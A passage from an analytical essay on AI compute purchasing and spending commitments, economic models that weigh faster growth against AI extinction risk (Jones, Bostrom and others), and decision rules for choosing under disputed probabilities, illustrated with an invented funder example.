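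An eightyfold annual rate means that revenue tripled in three months. At a tenfold rate, the top of Anthropic's range, it would have grown to 1.8 times its starting level. Revenue at the end of the quarter was therefore about 70 per cent above the top of the range, even though the annual rate was eight times as high. Demand was still more than Anthropic could serve, and it rented a data centre from its rival Elon Musk, as Fortune (2026) reported. By October its agreements with Musk's SpaceXAI were worth up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. According to the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available.

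A buyer who had extrapolated Anthropic's first-quarter growth would have ordered far too much capacity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third, an increase of 47 per cent, which would multiply revenue by 4.6 if sustained for a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a period of relatively weak models and expects growth to recover. Anthropic also went from a small operating profit to a small operating loss. That fits Amodei's view that AI companies make money when they have underestimated demand and lose it when they have overestimated demand, though two quarters are weak evidence.

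### Spending and commitments at the end of 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up figures from the accounts of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest spenders. The figures for OpenAI are less reliable, because the company does not publish accounts and most of the figures come from unnamed sources. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares two sets of figures given to investors. *From Bad To Worse* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile commentary, retells a Wall Street Journal report from early December. *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026) relays a report by The Information.

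| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest spenders, capital spending, July to September 2026 | Over $210 billion, up 84% in a year | Company accounts, added up by Fitzgerald |
| The same four, capital spending planned for 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company guidance, added up by Fitzgerald |
| Alphabet, future purchase commitments | $924 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic, committed spending, nearly all on computing | $895.4 billion | Company filing, from Financial Express |
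| OpenAI, planned spending on computing | $600 billion (February), $856 billion (July), about $750 billion (December) | Press reports, from Stan and Freedom Bunker |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue in November | About $50 billion | Press report, from Freedom Bunker |
| OpenAI, cash burn in 2026 | $45 billion | Press report, from CNA |

The December figure for OpenAI's computing runs to the end of the decade, but the earlier two may cover different years. $750 billion over five years is $150 billion a year, three times the company's current revenue. OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA. But its annualised revenue did not grow in October or November and was nearly 20 per cent below its internal target. Press figures can be badly wrong. In late September newspapers put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, but about $20 billion of that turned out to belong to its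 partners.

Anthropic's total is less reckless than Amodei's warning makes it look, because he was refusing to buy $1 trillion of computing *per year*. Some of Anthropic's payments fall due as late as 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic also had better reasons to order than when he gave the warning. Demand had exceeded its forecast, and it had about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a mistake was less likely to bankrupt it.

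### Waiting and staged contracts

The newsvendor rule assumes a single order that the company cannot revise. In practice, a company can order some capacity now and decide on the rest later, which economists call a real option. Suppose the company in the table's first row can buy missing capacity after it has seen demand, at an extra cost of *k* per unit. If *k* is below 2, it replaces *cᵤ* in the rule. If *k* is 1, the company should still order for 5x, but its expected cost falls from 3.6 to 2.1. If *k* is 0.4, it should order for only 3x and buy the rest when needed, which lowers its expected cost to 1.2. The company could then pay a supplier up to 2.4 to guarantee the late deliveries and be no worse off than before.

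Starting small is therefore best only if late capacity is cheap, with *k* below about 0.43 in this example. Late capacity is probably expensive when the whole industry is short of chips. But a company that is unsure about demand can secure land, power and buildings first and put off buying the chips, which lose value fastest. About 35 per cent of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on data centres, which generally have useful lives of seven to 40 years, and the rest went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of six years.

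A right to cancel, by contrast, reduces *cₒ*, so the buyer should order more at first. Anthropic has little of this protection. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a count of signed contracts, lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's as non-cancellable. Anthropic can still end the largest of these if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Another $218 billion is partly cancellable. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its $730 billion on the same list is firm.

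### Who bears the loss

If a company fails, it doesn't pay for all of its unused capacity. Suppose each surplus unit costs 8 in total, but lenders and suppliers would bear 7 of that, leaving the company with 1. With a shortage cost of 2, the company would order enough capacity for 5x, although the full costs justify only enough for 3x.

Several suppliers are exposed in this way. AIStockWire lists roughly $300 billion in contracts for Oracle, all of it from OpenAI. Amazon and Nvidia sell computing to OpenAI and also own part of it. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a funding round in which Amazon invested $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. If OpenAI doesn't get the customers it expects, both could lose sales while their shares in OpenAI lose value.

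Anthropic carries more of its own risk. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion even if it doesn't use the machines, while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. Lenders can discourage excessive orders by charging more for risky debt, but this works only if they judge demand better than the borrower does.

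### Rivals' orders

Companies also watch each other's orders. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of computing a year was worth much more than $300 billion, Patel replied that it was, if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. A rival with more capacity might train a better model and take customers away, and this risk pushes companies to order more. But if they all build more, prices fall and each unit of capacity earns less, which is a reason to order less.

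Amodei thinks the industry will settle into a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few companies each choose a quantity in response to the others. In the textbook version, three identical companies together supply three quarters of the amount at which profit would disappear, while a monopolist would supply half. The three companies therefore build 50 per cent more than would maximise their joint profit, but they still make money. Unlike the textbook companies, AI companies don't know what demand will be, so this result is little guide to their industry.

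Demand for one company's models is harder to predict than demand for AI as a whole because customers are willing to switch. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Freedom Bunker retells, OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell to the mid-30s. Rivals can partly protect each other from this risk by renting out spare machines, as SpaceXAI does to Anthropic. This helps when customers move from one company to another, but not when they all spend less.

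### Informed investment or a bubble

Optimists regard the build-out as informed investment because cloud companies see their customers' orders and usage long before outsiders do. Demand is also growing quickly. Revenue at Microsoft's Azure cloud business rose 48 per cent in the third quarter, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. If the optimists are right, new capacity will fill soon after it opens, rental prices will hold up, and revenue will eventually catch up with spending.

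Sceptics see a bubble in which companies order computing capacity because their rivals do and because investors are still willing to pay for it. They can point to a Reuters analysis, reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), which found that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. OpenAI also cut the target for its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion as doubts about infrastructure spending grew, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). If the sceptics are right, spending will follow share prices and the availability of credit more closely than usage, and companies with no business outside AI will be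 the first to default or renegotiate.

Idle machines alone would not prove the sceptics right. The company with costs of 9 and 1 orders for tenfold growth even though it sees a 70 per cent chance of having capacity left over. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's shortage doesn't show that its order was a mistake given what it knew. Spending cuts would be better evidence. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and if they cut back because investors have lost patience while usage is still growing fast, that would support the view that the spending is a bubble. Cuts made only after usage slows may just mean that a reasonable forecast turned out wrong.

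The two readings can also both be partly true. Sherwood News reported that Zuckerberg called a bubble "quite possible", yet he kept spending, which makes sense for a company that can survive one. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed, and several went bankrupt, but much of the fibre was still useful when demand caught up years later. AI servers won't stay useful as long. Alphabet writes off its servers over six years, so with equal write-offs each year, a server that sits unused for four years loses two thirds of its book value before it earns anything.

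## Weighing faster growth against catastrophe in economic models

A company that orders too many servers risks its own money and some of its lenders', but if advanced AI could cause human extinction, a company that builds it also risks everyone else's lives. Economists have tried to work out how much risk a society should accept for faster growth, and how much it should pay to reduce that risk. Their models simplify the choice to a few numbers. Depending on the assumptions, the highest acceptable risk ranges from about 1 per cent to anything short of certain extinction.

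### The highest acceptable risk

In the simplest version, a society decides once whether to use an AI. With probability δ everybody dies, which counts as a utility of zero. Otherwise consumption per person rises from *c₀* to *c₁* and stays there. Using the AI is the better choice if

(1 − δ) × u(c₁) ≥ u(c₀)

so the highest acceptable risk is

δ\* = 1 − u(c₀)/u(c₁)

We set present consumption to 1 and its utility to 6, a value from Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024). Americans typically value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000.

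The remaining input is the utility function, which describes how much each further gain in consumption is worth. Economists often use a family of functions with one parameter, γ, where a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. In all three functions below, present consumption has a utility of 6, and a 1 per cent rise adds about 0.01.

| Consumption rises to | γ = 1: u = 6 + log c | γ = 2: u = 7 − 1/c | γ = 3: u = 6.5 − 1/(2c²) |
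|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Infinity | 100% | 14% | 8% |

With logarithmic utility, each tenfold increase in consumption adds the same amount of utility, so a large enough gain justifies almost any risk. With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, and no gain in consumption justifies a risk above 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent.

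No evidence about AI can show which column is right. People's choices about insurance and dangerous jobs provide some evidence about their utility, but only near their current incomes, where the columns hardly differ. Jones finds it unappealing that, with γ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. That is a reason to doubt the first column, but it doesn't help in choosing between the other two.

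People with the same utility function can also disagree, because the poor have more to gain. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average should accept a 26 per cent risk for a tenfold increase, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 6 per cent.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones replaces the single decision with a choice of how many years to use the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by *g* and brings a probability *h* of extinction. Another year is worth having as long as the extra consumption outweighs the lives at risk:

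u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/h

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, so eventually they have too much to lose and should stop. Jones sets *g* at 10 per cent and *h* at 1 per cent.

| γ | Best length of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
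| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead, *g/h* is 5, which is below 6, so nobody should use the AI at all, whatever γ is. The decision to start therefore depends on whether the annual risk is below about 1.7 per cent, and γ only determines when to stop. Jones admits that both of his risk figures are "completely made up".

In this model, the economy doesn't grow without AI, and AI doesn't improve people's health. Jones drops both assumptions in a second model, where the extinction risk comes all at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable extinction risk.

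| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption is 7 per cent. This is half the 14 per cent in the one-step version, because here a society that refuses the AI still gets richer. Longer life has a much larger effect. Halving mortality would justify a risk of about 26 per cent even if AI added nothing to growth. This is because extra consumption quickly loses value, while extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years lost to extinction.

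Jones also tried giving more weight to the future. If AI doesn't extend life, the limit for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7 to 3 per cent, since extinction destroys more of what people value. If AI halves mortality, the limit rises to 91 per cent. That figure depends heavily on his choice of numbers. Total welfare is roughly inversely proportional to a net discount rate, which includes mortality, and in this example the rate falls from 0.55 to 0.05 per cent. Dividing by a rate so close to zero makes the future with AI look about eleven times as good. In another example, with a fixed number of births and lifespans twice as long, Jones gets a limit of 50 per cent.

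In all of these models, one planner decides for everyone and can do nothing to make the AI safer. Jones acknowledges that his model omits ways to improve safety and says it may be best to wait until further delay no longer lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, added the option of pausing while safety improves. He later found that his code had returned solutions that were only locally optimal. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, which implies lower limits on acceptable risk than his.

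### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If AI poses a risk of that size, spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP every year on reducing it. For comparison, a March 2025 draft of the paper estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

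The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that removed a fifth of it would be worth a fifth as much, or about 1 per cent of GDP a year. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified even without counting future generations. Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, quotes much larger results from the paper, including 5.9 per cent if spending removes a fifth of the risk and 29.5 per cent if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. In Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

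The shape of the utility function hardly matters here. With any of the three functions in the first table, permanently giving up 5 per cent of consumption is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by about 0.9 percentage points. Spending on this scale keeps people close to their present standard of living, so the calculation doesn't require knowing what a hundredfold increase would be worth. The result depends much more on whether the spending would reduce the risk at all, which can't be inferred from the value of a life.

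Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion for catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on prevention. Arguments from the value of all future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and they think democratic governments cannot ask for such sacrifices.

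### Whether standing still is safe

In Jones's model, a society that refuses the AI is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this is wrong if any dangerous technology already exists, because a society that stands still then lives with that technology's risk indefinitely. Technological progress can lower the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people richer, so that they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

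Suppose a civilisation needs 200 years of progress at its present pace before it can defend itself, and faces a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction every year until then. Its chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. If progress doubles in speed, the dangerous period lasts 100 years.

| Annual risk at double speed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0.2%, as before | 82% |
| 0.3% | 74% |
| 0.6% | 55% |

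Faster progress helps if it less than doubles the annual risk. Getting past a technology quickly is good if the danger comes from having it, but speed may be the problem if the danger comes from deploying new systems before anyone understands them. The 2024 version of the paper states the result for an acceleration that is the same in every sector. An AI boom that improved weapons faster than defences would not meet that condition.

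The idea goes back to a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner, who suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. He allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply as the economy grows and research yields less and less. The philosopher David Thorstad objected, according to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later versions make technology the source of the risk, which answers much of this objection.

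Carl Shulman raised an objection that is harder to answer in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. If so, more wealth would not increase safety, although getting through the dangerous period faster could still help.

In the one-step formula, rivalry can raise the risk that a country should accept. With γ = 2, a country that decides for the whole world should accept at most a 14 per cent risk, even for infinite consumption. Now suppose its rivals will create a 20 per cent risk whatever it does, and that it gains nothing unless it joins them. Refusing gives it an expected utility of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so it should join as long as the total risk is below 1 − 4.8/7, or 31 per cent. If every country reasons this way, they can end up with a risk that they would all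 have rejected if they had decided together.

### Bostrom's optimal timing

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the stakes in years of life. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then give people more expected years than never launching it, provided the chance of extinction is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

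The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 33 per cent if AI adds only 20 years. Bostrom's formulas give 44 per cent if people discount future years at 3 per cent annually, 72 per cent if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and 61 per cent if, on top of both, each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. His diminishing returns are mild because he takes them from studies of how people value length of life, which give a γ of about 0.26. Jones's much higher values apply to consumption, and this difference explains much of why Bostrom's patients should accept the operation so readily.

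Most of the paper is about when to launch. Let *m₀* be the annual risk of dying before superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* the risk afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

People face about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying from causes other than superintelligence during each year they wait to launch it, so waiting a year is worthwhile only if research makes the launch enough safer in that time. The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch levels follow from the formula.

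| Fall in risk per year | Launch at or below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Same, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting for safety research is pointless if it makes little progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. Bostrom also considers a version in which safety improves fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This version assumes the faster progress at that stage, so it is not evidence that a late pause would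 work.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

The most important objection concerns whose interests count. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit argued that besides long and pleasant lives, people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out as one part of a more plausible view. He added that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours speed.

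Another commenter suggested testing what happens if people give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months, with a 19 per cent risk at launch. With this modest sacrifice, people can wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch falls to 6 per cent.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching only against other threats to humanity. If those threats have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, and superintelligence would remove them, then in the same example it is best to launch when the risk is about 1 per cent, after waiting 29 years. With other numbers, Binder found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. He also warned that it is rational for selfish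 actors to accept more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might just lead them to launch sooner.

Several commenters objected that Bostrom treats death as the worst possible result. If the powerful used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, many people might prefer extinction. In the one-step formula with γ = 2, valuing the bad outcome at −6 instead of zero lowers the highest acceptable risk from 14 to 8 per cent.

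The model also ignores who gets the benefits. Bostrom notes that the chance of extinction can also represent the share of people who die. One reader pointed out that it would then be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years, slightly more than 40. Anyone who rejects that trade needs a rule that depends on more than the average.

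Other readers asked why Bostrom gives no probability that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. He agreed that such progress would justify waiting longer, but said it had been slow so far. In one case in his paper, mortality falls to the post-AI level before launch, and the best pauses get longer, though not dramatically so with 3 per cent discounting. A planner using this result still has to judge how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

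In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom denies that his analysis supports any particular policy, since nobody controls the date and a badly designed pause could become permanent or move development to less careful countries. That denial is fair to his equations, but people can easily quote his slogan, which begins with "swift", without mentioning the denial.

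### Finding the disagreement that matters

Suppose two government advisers put the chance that an AI would cause extinction at 2 and 10 per cent. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2, growth of 10 per cent and no effect on mortality, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9 per cent. The first adviser should favour using the AI and the second should oppose it, so better evidence about its safety could settle their disagreement. If the AI would halve mortality, the limit rises to 29 per cent and both should favour using it. They would then do better to check whether it really could extend life. With γ = 3 and no effect on mortality, both should oppose using it. In every case, both should support a safety programme that costs 5 per cent of consumption and halves the risk, because even on the lower estimate it would cut the risk by one percentage point.

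Users of these models must choose γ and estimate the risk of catastrophe themselves. The models also don't establish whether one group may accept a risk on behalf of another. In the one-step version with γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is a good bet for someone with an average income and a bad one for someone with twice as much, even if they agree on every fact about AI. A government that based its decision on the average income would accept the risk for both of them.

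## Rules for choosing when probabilities are not agreed

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when advisers disagree about a probability and the disagreement changes the best choice. Some rules use no probabilities, and others use a set of them.

This section compares the rules using an invented example. A funder has a single budget and three options. Sprint pays for work that is useful immediately, such as tests of today's AI models. Build pays for training researchers and founding institutions, which take years to become useful. Split divides the budget equally between Sprint and Build. The payoffs depend on when transformative AI arrives, and doing nothing has a payoff of zero.

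| Option | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Build | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Split | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The other two options average 5, 6.5 and 7. Split does slightly better than that because the first half of any budget goes to the best projects.

The funder has two advisers. One considers the three dates equally likely. The other gives them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

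| Option | Expected value, equal probabilities | Expected value, 50/30/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5.33 | **6.6** |
| Build | **7.0** | 5.1 |
| Split | 6.67 | 6.5 |

One adviser therefore recommends Build and the other recommends Sprint. Split is second on both lists, but only just.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Under maximin, the most cautious rule, the funder chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are 2 for Sprint, 0 for Build and 6 for Split, so the funder chooses Split.

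The rule compares options only by their worst payoffs. An option worth 5.9 in 2028 and 100 at either later date would lose to Split. The funder would have to reject Build even if the chance of arrival in 2028 were one in a million. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a milder rule, which takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst payoffs. In this example the funder should still choose Split if the worst payoff gets more than about 45 per cent of the weight, but the rule provides no way to set that weight.

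Savage proposed a different rule in 1951. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff in a scenario and the best payoff available in that scenario:

R(a, s) = maxᵦ u(b, s) − u(a, s)

where *b* ranges over all the options. Minimax regret tells the funder to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret in 2028 | Regret in 2035 | Regret in 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
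| Sprint | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Build | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Split | 4 | 2 | 5 | **5** |

The funder chooses Split again. Unlike maximin, this rule counts missed opportunities. It would favour the option worth 5.9, 100 and 100, because choosing Split instead would mean missing out on 93 if AI arrived late.

### How a rejected option can change the choice

Suppose we add a fourth option, a large academy that takes staff from existing projects and produces benefits only after 2035. Its payoffs are −2, 0 and 20.

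| Option | Largest regret without the academy | Largest regret with the academy |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 18 |
| Build | 10 | **10** |
| Split | **5** | 13 |
| Academy | not available | 12 |

Adding the academy raises the best payoff in 2045 from 12 to 20, so Split's regret there rises from 5 to 13. Build's regret in 2045 rises only to 8, so its largest regret is still the 10 from 2028. A funder who follows minimax regret now switches from Split to Build, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI and the funder doesn't want the academy. An adviser who prefers Build could therefore get it chosen by proposing an academy that nobody intends to found.

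Adding the academy doesn't change the choice under maximin, or under expected value with either adviser's probabilities. Some analysts measure regret as a fraction of the best payoff instead, and in this example the funder would then still choose Split. But adding an option can change the choice under that rule too. For example, a project worth 40 in 2028 and nothing later would change it from Split to Sprint.

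Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, who developed the robust decision making method, defend regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) give this much less weight than the problem that rejected options can affect the choice. A choice shouldn't depend on how many options are listed, they argue, because people can divide a policy into as many variants as they like. They also argue that regret misdescribes catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, it would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, although everyone's regret would be zero.

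### Satisficing with a fixed floor

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting an option that is good enough. With a floor of 5, the funder rejects Sprint, which falls below it in 2035 and 2045, and Build, which falls below it in 2028, leaving only Split. Any floor above 2 and up to 6 gives the same result. Adding the academy doesn't change the result either, because whether Split is good enough doesn't depend on the other options.

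With a floor of 8, no option is good enough at every date. The funder could then choose Build, which meets the floor at two dates, more than any other option. But counting dates gives each the same weight, and the list of dates is as arbitrary as the list of options. If the funder replaced 2028 with scenarios for 2027, 2028 and 2029, each with the 2028 payoffs, Sprint would meet the floor in three of the five scenarios and Build in two.

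A floor also permits options that nobody should choose. A badly managed version of Split, worth 5 at every date, meets the floor even though the original is better at all three dates. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the floor as only a necessary condition. The funder would first remove the options that fail it, then choose among the rest on other grounds, such as by discarding any option that is worse than another in every scenario.

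Simon justified satisficing for people who meet options one at a time, such as someone selling a house, because stopping at the first acceptable offer saves them effort. The funder can see all the options at once, so a preference for "good enough" needs a different justification.

### Maxmin expected utility

Maximin discards the advisers' probabilities altogether. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that keeps them without choosing between them. For each option, the funder calculates the expected utility under every prior in a set *P* and keeps the lowest result:

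V(a) = min over p in P of Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

The funder then chooses the option with the highest *V*. With the two advisers' priors, *V* is 5.33 for Sprint, 5.1 for Build and 6.5 for Split, so the funder chooses Split.

The rule can explain a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because at least one colour must have a probability of 50 per cent or more. Someone who considers a range of possible proportions, and judges each bet by the least favourable one, would prefer the first urn for both colours.

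The rule's recommendation depends largely on which priors are in *P*. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility when *P* contains one prior, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible prior. Suppose the second adviser had given the dates probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 per cent instead. Build would then be worth at least 7.0 under both priors and Split at most 6.8, so the funder should choose Build. A funder can therefore become more cautious by consulting one more pessimistic adviser.

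Mogensen and Thorstad criticise maxmin expected utility for giving the most extreme priors too much influence. Suppose two policies do equally badly under the extreme priors, but one does far better under all the moderate ones. The rule treats them as equally good, and if the other policy does even slightly better under the extreme priors, the rule ranks it higher.

More permissive rules don't help the funder much. One such rule allows any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. If the set contains only the two advisers' priors, this rule allows Sprint and Build but forbids Split. Another rule forbids an option only if a single rival beats it under every prior, and it allows all three. A strict rule that requires an option to be best under every prior allows none.

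### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best guess and asks how wrong it can be before a plan stops being good enough. Let *p̂* be the best guess of a probability, *r* the lowest acceptable expected payoff and *h* the size of the error. The robustness of an option is

ĥ(a, r) = the largest h for which EU(a) ≥ r for every p within h of p̂

For a given *r*, the planner chooses the option with the largest ĥ. In the funder's case, let *p* be the probability of arrival in 2028, with the remaining probability divided equally between the two later dates. The expected payoffs are 3 + 7p for Sprint, 10.5 × (1 − p) for Build and 7 − p for Split. The table uses one third as the best guess for *p* and shows how many percentage points that guess can be off by.

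| Lowest acceptable expected payoff | Sprint | Build | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 points | 19 points | **Any error** |
| 6.5 | Fails at the best guess | 5 points | **17 points** |
| 6.65 | Fails at the best guess | **3.3 points** | 1.7 points |

Split is safe whatever the true probability is if the funder demands a payoff of only 5, but Build is better if the funder demands 6.65. The table shows the tradeoff between expected payoff and protection against error, and the funder has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

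The last row also shows the method's main weakness. Build wins because it tolerates a slightly larger error near the guess. If the true probability were 60 per cent, Build would be worth only 4.2 and Split 6.4, but the method does not consider errors nearly that large. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of the theory, objects that under severe uncertainty the guess is likely to be badly wrong, so there is little reason to examine only the probabilities close to it. He has also shown that the calculation is a form of maximin, applied near the guess instead of to the whole range.

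Ben-Haim's supporters reply that the best guess is all a planner has, and that every plan would fail a worst-case analysis over an unlimited range. This is a fair defence of using info-gap to check how much a plan depends on a good estimate, but it is much less convincing for AI, where even the members of the AI Futures Project differ by up to 30 points over a single event.

### Whether robust satisficing is a rational norm

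Analysts who work on deep uncertainty often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that is good enough across the widest range of circumstances. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose that it replace utility maximisation as a standard of rationality under severe uncertainty. They think people who claim to be maximising in such conditions may be deceiving themselves.

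A Bayesian can accept robust satisficing as a rule of thumb for people who can't do the full expected utility calculation, while still holding that expected utility determines which choice is best. The dispute over its status matters when the two methods recommend different choices. If robust satisficing is a rational norm, the funder should keep to it, but if it is a rule of thumb, the funder should drop it as soon as somebody produces a decent set of probabilities.

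Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a policy can be best under a planner's preferred probabilities and catastrophic under others that fit the evidence just as well. This is a reason to care about robustness, but it doesn't explain why a planner should settle for an option that is good enough instead of choosing the one that is best under the most priors. The management scientist Martin Starr proposed that second rule in 1966, and the developers of robust decision making cite it as an inspiration.

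The two versions lead the funder to different choices. Every possible way of dividing 100 per cent probability among the three dates has equal weight.

| Option | Share of priors under which it is best | Share under which its expected value is at least 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 25% | 52% |
| Build | **59%** | 77% |
| Split | 16% | **100%** |

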